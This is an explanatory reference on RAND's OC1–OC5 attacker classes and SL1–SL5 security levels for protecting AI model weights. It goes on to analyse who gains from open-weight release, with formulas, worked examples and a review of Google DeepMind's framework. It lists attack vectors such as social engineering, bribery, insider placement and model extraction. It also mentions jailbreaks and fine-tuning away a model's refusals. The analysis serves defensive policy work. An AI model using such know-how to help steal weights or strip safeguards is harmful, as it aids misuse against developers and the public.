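# RAND's attacker classes OC1 to OC5 and the question of who gains from open-weight release

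## RAND's five attacker classes and what they were made for

The operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, are a five-step scale for grading attempts to steal an artificial intelligence model. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, drew up the scale to help AI companies work out how well they need to guard their models, and against whom. It runs from OC1, a single amateur with a few days and $1,000, to OC5, a thousand specialists with years to work and the backing of a state. Developers and researchers have since used the classes to consider who could misuse a model, and so whether its developer should publish it for anyone to download. Theft and publication both give people outside the company that trained a model access to its weights.

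### Weights, access and release

An AI model takes an input, such as a typed question, and computes an output from it. The weights are the numbers that govern this computation, and a developer sets them by training the model on a vast number of examples. Nearly all the cost of making a model goes into producing its weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs far less, under half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) by a 2024 estimate. Someone who has the weights can therefore avoid the cost of training, run the model on their own hardware and alter it as they like.

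Some developers keep their weights private and offer closed access, in which users send inputs through a web page or a programming interface and get outputs back. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and cut off users who break the rules. Users still get round some of these safeguards with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or by customising a closed model through the developer's interface, according to NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that a 2023 executive order charged with studying open models. But NTIA found that open models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

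In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Users can then customise the model, most often by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data and takes far less money, skill and computing power than training from scratch. A firm can use fine-tuning to make a model work in a neglected language, and someone else can use it just as effectively to strip out the safety training and pass the altered copy, a derivative model, on to others. NTIA adds that the developer cannot see what users do or stop them. Because users run the model on their own or rented machines, a hospital or a bank can keep its data private, but nobody is well placed to notice misuse.

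A developer cannot take back released weights. A hosting site can delete the files, but people who have downloaded them can keep sharing them by other routes. Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. Weight theft, or obtaining a closed model's weights without permission, can also be irreversible. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its sources are press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

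Whether any of this is dangerous depends on uplift, which is how much better someone does at a harmful task with a model than without it. A trained microbiologist and a person who gave up biology at school may get very different uplift from the same model. Their domain knowledge, meaning what they already know about the task's field, affects what help they need and whether they can use it.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. NTIA counts the risk from publishing a powerful general-purpose model as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from such models under closed access, exceeds the risk from weaker models and ordinary technology such as search engines, and goes beyond the risk from weights already published. This excludes the risk from a model that only repeats what a search engine finds in a minute. The agency cautions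 that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. It also concedes that researchers mostly study models after release, so the evidence that could justify withholding a model may arrive too late.

### A scale for operations

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the RAND report that contains the classes, for two groups that lacked a common vocabulary: security teams at AI companies, and policymakers who wanted to know whether the companies' precautions were any good. By then companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to publish safety frameworks, voluntary policies that tie a model's capabilities to the precautions its developer promises to take. These policies often named the kinds of attacker a model should be safe from, but according to Nevo and colleagues, they did not yet contain concrete plans for protecting models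 from those attackers.

That omission matters more now than it did then. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give one to the EU AI Office, and California's SB-53 law requires large developers to publish theirs.

The term "sophisticated attackers" is too vague for documents like these, so RAND used numbers to define its attacker classes. Each definition describes one operation against one organisation.

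| Class and title | People | Skill | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure; no access to the organisation |
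| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure; no access to the organisation. Insiders have far fewer resources and less expertise, but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in several professions, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
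| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, in several professions | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades; the same state resources |

Each class describes a type of operation, and the same actor can run operations in several classes. An experienced hacker who launches untargeted attacks is running an OC1 operation. A capable hacker group's opportunistic attacks fall in OC2, but the group can reach OC3 when it commits its best people for months. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. A country can therefore be able to mount an OC5 operation, but it is strictly a mistake to say that the country itself "is OC5". One also has to ask whether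 it would use such an operation against a particular model.

Each class covers operations up to roughly the capability of the team in its definition, so an attack by 40 people with $4 million, too large for OC3, falls in OC4. Nevo and colleagues describe the classes as thresholds along a continuum, and each class includes the capacities of all the classes below it. A state operation at OC4 can therefore do anything that a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee can, both of whom RAND places in OC3. Without this rule the scale would be of little use to defenders, because a company that could hold off one class could not assume it was safe from the weaker ones.

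RAND gives the titles only as intuitive examples, and when a title conflicts with a definition, the definition applies. For example, an amateur who spends $50,000 over half a year is well outside OC1.

The scale raises money, expertise, headcount, infrastructure and existing access together from one class to the next, although they are separate attributes. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge this simplification as a limitation. They advise readers to pick the class that best fits the operation they fear and to adjust where the fit is poor.

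The steps between classes are also uneven. Budgets rise by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100, while headcount stays at one from OC1 to OC2 and then grows tenfold at each step. Spending per head is $100,000 in both OC3 and OC4, although the OC4 team works for longer and can draw on a state's resources. These figures are orders of magnitude rather than precise prices, and RAND warns that the price of an attack is a poor guide to what a state can do.

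RAND offers some figures for comparison with the upper end of its scale, which is $1 billion over several years for a single target. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to documents that the Washington Post reported on. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million. Next to those budgets, $1 billion for one target is a very large commitment, but the richest states could conceivably make it.

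### What each class can do

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their concluding chapter) to learn what security teams should prepare for, which attackers' headcounts and budgets do not show on their own. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The rest were six government officials who specialise in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

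With the experts' help, the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways someone might get closer to a model's weights. Many are ordinary, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated, guessing passwords, or talking an employee into giving something away. Others are espionage techniques, such as bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, and reading a computer's stray electromagnetic emissions. The least likely is a military takeover of the premises. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented considered it nascent but likely, or if several of them testified to cases that never became public.

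The experts then estimated how feasible each vector is for each class. Each score stands for a 20-point band of probability, from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). Eight of the 38 rows illustrate the spread of scores.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
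| Finding and exploiting individual unknown flaws | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct access to unknown flaws at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate on the staff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reconstructing a model by querying it (model extraction) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The experts judge that the low classes do better in the upper rows than one might expect, and past attacks support them. RAND points to SamSam, ransomware whose operators used flaws identified in 2010 to 2012 to break into neglected systems between 2015 and 2018. They had reportedly made $5.9 million by the end of that period. For $180, an attacker can also buy a cable that gives full remote control of a device.

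A score is easy to misread, though, because an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker nearer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. RAND told its experts to imagine one operation against an average technology company with only the protections that everybody has, plus any particular defence the attack is meant to defeat. The 5 for social engineering under OC3 means that a syndicate will very probably trick somebody into doing something useful to the attack, not that it has an 80 per cent chance of stealing the model.

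The estimate also combines three conditions in one number: that the weakness exists in the target, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to bear the costs and risks. Actors within a class vary, so each score is based on whichever one is best at that attack. The scores therefore overstate the chances of any real attacker who has to carry out several attacks in a row.

Each score also covers only a single attempt. If *n* operations each succeed independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 0.2, the top of the lowest band, ten attempts have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. RAND gives no formula but notes that where many operations of one class are likely, the chance that one of them succeeds is higher than the score suggests. Scores of 1 under OC1 are therefore little reassurance if there are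 thousands of amateurs.

Nevo and colleagues describe each published score as a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than an arithmetic mean, reached after several rounds of feedback and a set of in-person workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to start with the tentative scores they thought were wrong. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of figures. The researchers disregarded any claim that a class could not do something its members had demonstrably done.

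The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and what OC1 to OC3 can do, but their opinions varied widely on OC4 and OC5, and on physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence. On attacks specific to AI systems, they agreed mainly that the uncertainty was large. The scores are therefore structured expert judgements that have not been tested against outcomes, and they are most reliable for the weaker classes. RAND suspects that any errors for the strongest classes are underestimates, because most state operations never come to light and would be missing from a count of known attacks.

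RAND treats a vector as feasible for a class when it scores above 1. By that test, 10 of the 38 vectors are feasible for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is from the lone professional (OC2) to the well-funded group or insider (OC3), and the step from criminals to states is smaller. Nevo and colleagues are inconsistent about how many vectors only states can use. They write of eight that are out of reach up to OC3 and feasible above it, but in their summary they write of "about a dozen". Their table of scores shows nine, or eight without military takeover, which is infeasible even for OC4.

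### The security levels

Nevo and colleagues also used the scores to construct five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs to withstand the OC class of the same number. General security standards have recently moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. Nevo and colleagues think this is reasonable when a company risks only its own money, but a problem when the rest of society has an interest in the company's security.

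RAND assigned each protective measure to a security level (SL) by finding the weakest attacker class for which the attack it guards against scores above 1. Searching for individual unknown flaws scores 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, so defences against it start at SL2. Placing a candidate on the staff scores 1 for OC1 through OC3 and 3 for OC4, so defences against it start at SL4. The rule was a starting point, and the final lists also reflect further consultation and the principle that defences should back one another up in case some fail.

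SL1 amounts to sensible use of commercial products, with multifactor authentication, regular updates and basic training. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off individual devices, and outside reviewers test the system. To counter the threat from employees, SL3 lets few people work with the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software alone and wants hardware to limit how fast data can leave. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

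RAND pairs each attacker class with a security level, but the top two pairings are closer to statements of intent. Its claims get weaker as the levels rise. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs. RAND says only that one could plausibly claim an SL5 system would thwart most top-priority state operations, and it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build such a system. The experts disagreed most about this end of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

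Nevo and colleagues also decline to say which level any given model needs. They write that the choice depends on what the model can do, whether its capabilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether comparable capabilities are already available by other means. The last consideration is marginal risk. Protecting a model against OC5 attackers does little for public safety if a rival has already put a model with the same abilities on the internet.

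### Published models

RAND's analysis excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure, including published models. Once a model is public, RAND writes, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". This reasoning is hard to fault, since anyone can download an identical copy. RAND gives only one sentence of advice on whether to publish a model in the first place, which is that the decision should take account of whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

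To follow that advice, a developer needs a view about what people would do with the model, and the OC classes do not provide one. The scores cover an attack only until the attacker reaches the weights. Beyond that point, RAND relies on a general claim that abusing a model without restrictions is "eminently feasible" for anyone who has its weights, its architecture and the computing power to run it. A thief might infer the architecture from the weights. RAND left out misuse through legitimate interfaces and planning for harm after a theft.

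RAND's technical assumptions are also about theft. RAND assumes that frontier models are terabytes in size, which makes unauthorised copying easier to detect or prevent, and that customers need the models around the clock, so a company cannot simply keep the weights offline. Both assumptions matter a great deal for guarding a data centre but are irrelevant when a developer releases the weights openly.

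### The same classes for another secret

In July 2026, RAND extended its scale from the theft of model weights to the theft of know-how that makes AI systems better (training methods, model designs and ways of getting more out of a finished model). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the 2024 definitions of OC1 to OC5 unchanged, including the dollar figures, and adds five insight security levels to match. A company can choose different levels for its weights and its know-how. It might protect its weights at the fourth level and its know-how at the second if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

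Attackers in the same classes had better prospects when the target was know-how, which is held in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some of which can be passed on in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked with a list of 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to know-how, and twenty experts contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, half of them in person. The experts judged several of the 44 feasible for every class, including OC1, among them careless configuration, indiscreet former employees and tampering with the outside software on which a company builds. In 2024 that kind of tampering had scored 1 for OC1, but the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the later experts gave yes-or-no ratings that the researchers then converted to a five-point scale. Still, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sensibly explain that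 such attacks succeed mainly through the defender's human and procedural failures and require little technical sophistication. An OC class defines an attacker's capabilities, but his success also depends on what he is trying to steal and how well its owner protects it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare what a thief gains from stolen weights and from stolen know-how, which the 2024 report had mostly taken for granted. A thief who has the weights can run and fine-tune the model at once, without doing any research. A stolen training method may be worth more in the long run because it can improve successive generations of models, but only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A thief who lacks these can still sell the method to someone better equipped. They therefore argue that the value of stolen know-how depends much more on who receives it than the value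 of stolen weights does.

They make a partial exception for techniques applied after the main training, such as fine-tuning and clever prompting. These are cheap and fairly simple, and small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen models whose weights are already public. Such people would not need to break into anything to get the model, and none of the five definitions describes them.

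## From who could steal a model to who gains when it is released

RAND built its scale to work out who could steal a model's weights. Once a developer releases the weights openly, an amateur with $1,000 and a state team of a thousand can download the same files. The important question is then what each of them can do with the model that they could not do before.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that releasing a model exposes it to every tier of actor at once, and that the developer cannot admit some and exclude others. The researchers work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. Their tiers run from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, through skilled developers and professional teams, to actors with the expertise, data and computing power of an AI company.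 None of the tiers depends on an ability to break into anything. Tse and colleagues conclude that the capability threshold at which developers start to worry may need to be lower for an open model than for a closed one.

The people who gain most from a model's release may be those who could never have stolen it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety frameworks. In its framework, Google DeepMind expects actors with low to medium resources to get the most uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and considers them unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of OC3. This is reassuring for a company deciding how well to guard closed weights, but it is a reason for caution about publishing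 them, because release would give these actors a model that even moderate security would have kept from them.

### The gain from release

Two quantities define how much an attacker class gains from an open-weight release. Let *v*ᵢ be how much more class *i* can do with the weights than it already can with closed access and existing open models. Let *a*ᵢ be the chance that the class would have stolen the weights had they stayed closed.

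If the developer releases the model, the class gets *v*ᵢ for certain. If the developer keeps it closed, the class gets *v*ᵢ only by stealing the weights, so on average it can expect *a*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ. The gain from release is the difference between the two:

gainᵢ = *v*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ = (1 − *a*ᵢ) × *v*ᵢ

The notation is this reference's own, not RAND's. A class's gain from release ranges from zero, if it was certain to steal the model, to the whole of *v*ᵢ, if it could never have stolen it.

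The definition of *v*ᵢ follows NTIA's account of marginal risk. Zhang reports a case in which comparison with existing models removes most of the apparent effect. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting involved in dangerous biology. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, but two Chinese models that were already public, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably. This means *v* was small for everyone on that test, although OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

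A released model can also have a positive *v* even when it is weaker than a closed one. The closed model may refuse a dangerous request, but anyone with the released model's weights can train its refusals away.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer secures a model at SL3, the level at which RAND expects a system to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not states. The figures below are invented, the units of *v* are arbitrary, and each gain is for one typical actor in the class.

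| Class | Chance of theft if closed (*a*) | What the weights add (*v*) | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| OC2 | 0.02 | 4 | 3.92 |
| OC3 | 0.10 | 6 | 5.40 |
| OC4 | 0.60 | 3 | 1.20 |
| OC5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |

The chance of theft jumps after OC3 because SL3 is not meant to stop states. *v* peaks in the middle, assuming that amateurs cannot do much with a large model and that the strongest states can already do most of what it offers.

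There is some support for the low value given to OC1. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues distinguish between available and accessible models in *Beyond Release* (2025). A published model is available to everybody, but people need hardware, technical skill and a version that suits their purpose to use it. Tse and colleagues likewise expect the risk from the largest open models to concentrate among well-resourced actors, who can afford to run and fine-tune them. But Solaiman and colleagues point out that a good user interface can put a model within reach of malicious people with little computer literacy. The value of 1 for OC1 could therefore rise after release without any change to the weights.

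In the table, the better a developer protected a model, the more classes gain access when it publishes the weights. At SL3, the first three classes would probably not have obtained the weights without the release. At SL1, a syndicate might have had an 80 per cent chance of stealing the model, so its gain from release would fall from 5.40 to 1.20. At SL5, an OC4 operation's chance of stealing the model might drop to 5 per cent, and its gain from release would rise from 1.20 to 2.85.

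Under this formula, a developer with poor security can truthfully say that releasing its model adds little, since thieves would soon have taken it. The formula compares release with the developer's actual security, so it rewards negligence. A regulator would do better to set *a* to the value it would have with proper security, and to treat the poor security as a separate failing.

The table also shows that the largest gain need not go to the weakest or the strongest class. OC3 gains most here because a syndicate can use the model well and would probably have failed to steal it. But that ranking depends on the invented values of *v*. If the model were good at guiding beginners through laboratory work, and *v* for OC1 were 6 instead of 1, the amateurs' gain would be 5.94, the largest in the table. Google DeepMind's view of CBRN uplift suggests a pattern closer to this one.

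To estimate risk from these gains, a developer would also have to know how many actors of each kind exist, how many of them want to do harm, and how bad the harm would be. A gain of 0.99 for each of several thousand amateurs could easily matter more than a gain of 5.40 for each of a few dozen syndicates. The OC definitions don't include counts of actors.

### States that could steal the model anyway

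The low figure for OC5 is the basis of a common argument for release, that the most dangerous adversaries lose nothing when a company keeps its weights closed, because they can steal them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in July 2024 when the company released Llama 3.1. In a post quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI to maintain US lead*, he wrote that closing models to keep them from China "will not work". He described China as very good at espionage and thought a model that fits on a thumb drive was relatively easy to steal. According to TIME, he added that most technology companies are far from secure enough to prevent such a theft. He expected that if models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best ones, while startups and universities would not.

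He had a point about security, since RAND judged in the same year that nobody could yet build a system at SL5. His claim about the thumb drive is more doubtful. RAND assumes that frontier models are terabytes in size, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 needs at least 405 gigabytes of memory even when compressed, according to Solaiman and colleagues. Still, if *a* is close to 1 for a top state, the formula gives a gain close to zero however useful the model is.

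But a state that can steal a model may not try, since it reserves OC5 operations for its few top priorities. The chance of theft is the chance that the state tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If it would succeed 95 per cent of the time but would try to steal only one model in five, *a* is 0.19 instead of 0.95, and with *v* at 1 the gain from release is 0.81 instead of 0.05. RAND's feasibility scores do not measure the chance that a state tries, because they assume that an operation against the weights is already under way.

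How scarce these operations are depends on the security level. At SL3, a state can probably succeed with an OC4 operation, and the leading cyber powers can run plenty of those, so they gain little from release. At SL4, which should stop most OC4 operations, they would have to devote one of their few top-priority efforts to stealing the model. Zuckerberg's argument therefore weakens as a company's security improves.

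Theft also has drawbacks that a download does not. Thieves risk discovery, and RAND notes that each use of a secret software flaw may expose it and spoil it for other operations. RAND's OC4 operation lasts a year and its OC5 operation lasts years, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. These drawbacks can be smaller than they look, because states develop their tools once and use them many times.

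Let *c* be the part of the model's value that a successful thief loses to all this. Stolen weights are then worth *v* − *c*, and the gain from release becomes (1 − *a*) × *v* + *a* × *c*. With *a* at 0.95, *v* at 1 and an invented *c* of 0.4, the gain is 0.43, more than eight times the figure in the table. Counting the cost of failed attempts would raise it slightly. The gain is still far below the syndicate's 5.40, so the argument holds as a claim about who gains most, but it is wrong to claim that top states gain nothing.

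Its defenders' better reply is that such states can train comparable models themselves. This reply concerns *v* and does not depend on anyone's skill at theft. Zhang cites DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a Chinese open model from December 2025, which scored above OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests and level with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. A state whose own companies produce models like that has little need for an American one. For such a state, *v* should also exclude whatever its own developers could build, which the definition above does not do.

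Even so, *v* is unlikely to be exactly zero. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) grants that states already have significant capabilities but argues that they can use AI to support their human operators, work faster and perhaps find new methods of attack. The release adds these benefits only for states that lack an equally good model of their own. RAND's fourth class includes many intelligence agencies, most of them in countries with no frontier AI company. North Korea, for example, has a large hacking budget but no leading AI developer. To reproduce a model's weights, a country needs the computing power, the data and the training methods. The reply therefore works well for China but badly for most of the other states that might attempt a theft.

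Zuckerberg's own argument has since moved in this direction. Meta now plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. In an August 2026 essay quoted by Fortune (2026), he argued that American open models should be the best in the world. He also opposed restricting access to foreign ones. If good Chinese models are free to download, they lower *v* for every class, including criminals. This supports release more broadly than the espionage argument, which concerned only the last row or two of the table. Zuckerberg wanted startups and universities to have the models that thieves would get anyway, but open release also makes them available to fraud rings.

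### Operations and actors

The formula also shows a mismatch in the classes, which grade operations rather than actors. Grading operations works for theft, because the defender has one thing to protect and only needs to know how strong an attempt to steal it might be. After a release there is no theft attempt to grade, so the developer has to consider actors and what they might later do with the model, such as commit a series of frauds or attack a hospital's computers.

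The subscript *i* in the formula therefore covers two different operations, which may fall in different classes. The chance of theft depends on the operation an actor would mount to get the weights, while *v* depends on what the actor would do with them afterwards.

A hacker group might usually work at OC2 but be able to reach OC3 with months of effort. If it doesn't think a particular model is worth that effort, its chance of stealing the model is the same as OC2's, which is 0.02 in the example. Once the weights are released, the group could use the model in its most ambitious extortion scheme, for which *v* is 6. Its gain is 0.98 × 6, or 5.88. This is more than the table gives for either OC2 or OC3, so an analyst who put the group in either row would underestimate its gain.

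Insiders, by contrast, lose their main advantage once the weights are public. RAND puts a disgruntled employee in OC3 alongside crime syndicates because a company has to invest about as much to defend against one as against the other. The employee's access to the company may have given him a far better chance of stealing the model than the syndicate had, but he has only his own money and skills with which to misuse it.

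Writers who borrow RAND's scale for operations often apply it to actors without saying so. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a set of nine risk models, describes one attacker as an individual amateur criminal "having OC1 levels of operational capacity". This shorthand does little harm when a model covers a single type of crime, as that one does, but it misleads when a developer asks what a release would do for the same person across everything he might attempt.

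### Filling in the two terms

RAND's scale is a reasonable starting point for estimating the chance that a model will be stolen. It provides a shared vocabulary, and a closed model's security level indicates roughly which classes of attacker it would keep out. The order of the classes is also fairly dependable, since each class has the capacities of those below it.

The scale does not supply the numbers. As Stelling and colleagues point out, an SL2 system can "likely" thwart most OC2 operations, but RAND attaches no probability to "likely". The feasibility scores do represent probabilities, but only for single steps of an attack on an average company. A developer would have to estimate *a* for its own systems, over the period in which its model stays ahead of those people can download elsewhere, because a theft that takes two years hardly matters if open models catch up within one.

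RAND's scale is almost no use for estimating *v*. The skill in its lower classes is skill in information security, which helps a person break into a data centre but has very little bearing on whether he could culture a virus. A trained microbiologist who has never hacked anything might not even reach OC1. Zhang therefore treats prior domain knowledge as a separate attribute from technical sophistication. There is also no reason for *v* to rise from one class to the next as the capacity for theft does. Within a class, *v* can differ by harm, so the same model can greatly help a lone professional with fraud but not with pathogens.

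Estimating *v* requires experiments on people. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave novices biosecurity questions and access to several leading AI models. These novices answered about four times as accurately as those who had only internet search. The trial is good evidence that models help beginners with knowledge tasks, but it measures uplift over a search engine. To estimate *v* for a new open model, a trial would have to give the comparison group existing open models and ordinary filtered access to closed ones. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still lack systematic comparisons of this kind.

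Even a well-chosen baseline changes over time. Each release adds to the stock of open models, so the next developer compares its own model with a more capable set and finds a smaller *v*. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up across releases that each look acceptable. If ten releases in turn each add half a unit for OC3, each developer has added little, but the syndicates are five units better off than before the first release. Tse and colleagues advise developers to check periodically whether the accumulated change has moved the point at which a release is acceptable.

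## How safety frameworks and risk models have borrowed the classes

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to decide how well to guard a closed model, and the EU's code of practice uses it in much the same way. A team led by SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, uses the classes to describe criminals and states that might use AI for cyberattacks. None of them uses the classes to decide whether to publish a model, but each use required a judgement about who would want the model or gain from it. Those judgements are relevant to open release even when the conclusions don't apply to it.

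### Google DeepMind's OC3 clause

The clearest case is version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The company defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could raise the risk of severe harm without precautions, and recommends a security level for each. It takes the security levels from RAND but adopts only their goals, so it can choose its own measures.

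A model reaches the CBRN threshold when it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for such a model. It reasons that a theft or leak of the weights could be highly damaging because defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build. But it also considers these actors, who would probably gain the most, unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's OC3 groups.

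The argument is that the people the model would help most have modest resources, so they can't mount the kind of operation that RAND puts in OC3. RAND designed SL2 to stop OC1 and OC2 operations, so SL2 will keep the weights away from these people, and SL3 would add little protection against them.

This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it depends on a premise Google DeepMind does not state, that groups able to mount an OC3 operation will neither use the model for CBRN weapons themselves nor pass it on. It is plausible that a ransomware gang would not use the model this way. It is much less safe to assume that the gang would not pass it on, because it can sell the model or post it online, and people of modest means would then have the weights without having stolen anything. Google DeepMind mentions leaks in its first consideration, but its second consideration covers only theft by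 the people who would do the harm.

Open release has the same result as a public leak, except that the developer chooses it. In the formula above, low to medium resourced actors have a high *v* and a low *a*. Suppose *v* is 6 and *a* is 0.02. While the model stays closed, each of these actors can expect 0.12 units of benefit, which might well justify moderate security. On release, each gets 6 units, fifty times as much. The clause depends entirely on the difficulty of theft, and these actors would no longer need to steal the model, so a developer can't cite the clause to support a release, and Google DeepMind does not do so.

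### The provision for open release

A separate provision on publication lets Google DeepMind accept less than the recommended security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The provision does not specify which attackers count towards the risks or how to weigh them, and it does not use the OC classes.

Before Google DeepMind makes a model above a misuse threshold available outside the company, precautions must also have reduced the risk of severe harm to an appropriate level. Most of the precautions it lists, such as monitoring, moderating accounts, patching jailbreaks and verifying users, work only while the developer runs the model. The company acknowledges that releasing weights may allow people to remove any safeguards. An open model above the CBRN threshold would therefore have to qualify mostly on another ground the company allows,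 that similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public.

That is a reasonable test of marginal risk to apply to a release. For the threshold itself, however, Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a model can cross it while adding almost nothing to what existing open models offer. More worryingly, a model can fall just short of the threshold and still be the most helpful open model available to a would-be poisoner. Google DeepMind considers the severe risk from any model below the thresholds acceptable for deployment, and it sets no lower threshold for models whose weights it publishes.

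Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could also let standards weaken across the industry. Google DeepMind makes the same comparison for security and may accept a level that matches what other companies apply to similar models.

### States in the cyber entry

Google DeepMind also recommended SL2 in version 3.0 for models that can greatly assist cyberattacks, but it had a different attacker in mind. It writes that such models might interest well-resourced state actors. SL2 would not seriously hinder a state that can mount OC4 operations. Google DeepMind accepts this because automated cyber-defence and social adaptation might limit the harm after a theft, and because higher security would hold back innovation.

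The two entries thus have the same security level for nearly opposite reasons. The people who would gain the most from the model in the CBRN entry probably can't steal it, whereas the likely thieves in the cyber entry probably can, but Google DeepMind expects society to cope.

The cyber argument applies better to open release than the CBRN one does, because it concerns what happens after the weights get out. Defenders who could adapt to a stolen model might also adapt to a published one. They could use the published model themselves, and they would at least know it existed, whereas a state would keep its theft quiet. But a release also gives the model to every extortion gang, while a theft might give it to only one intelligence service. Adaptation takes time, and Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers over defenders, at least in the short term.

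Google DeepMind reserves higher security levels for models that speed up AI research. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. It worries that someone with the second kind of model and enough computing power could quickly reach much more dangerous capabilities. The people who would gain most from such a model are also among the most capable thieves, so reasoning from who gains leads to a high security level instead of a moderate one. Google DeepMind notes that RAND did not design its framework for this kind of risk, but calls it the most useful reference in the area.

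### The 2026 revision

According to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), Google DeepMind published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, and it was still the newest version on 23 September. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the OC3 clause and the provision for open release, but raises the recommended security for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks from SL2 to what the company calls "Security Level 2+".

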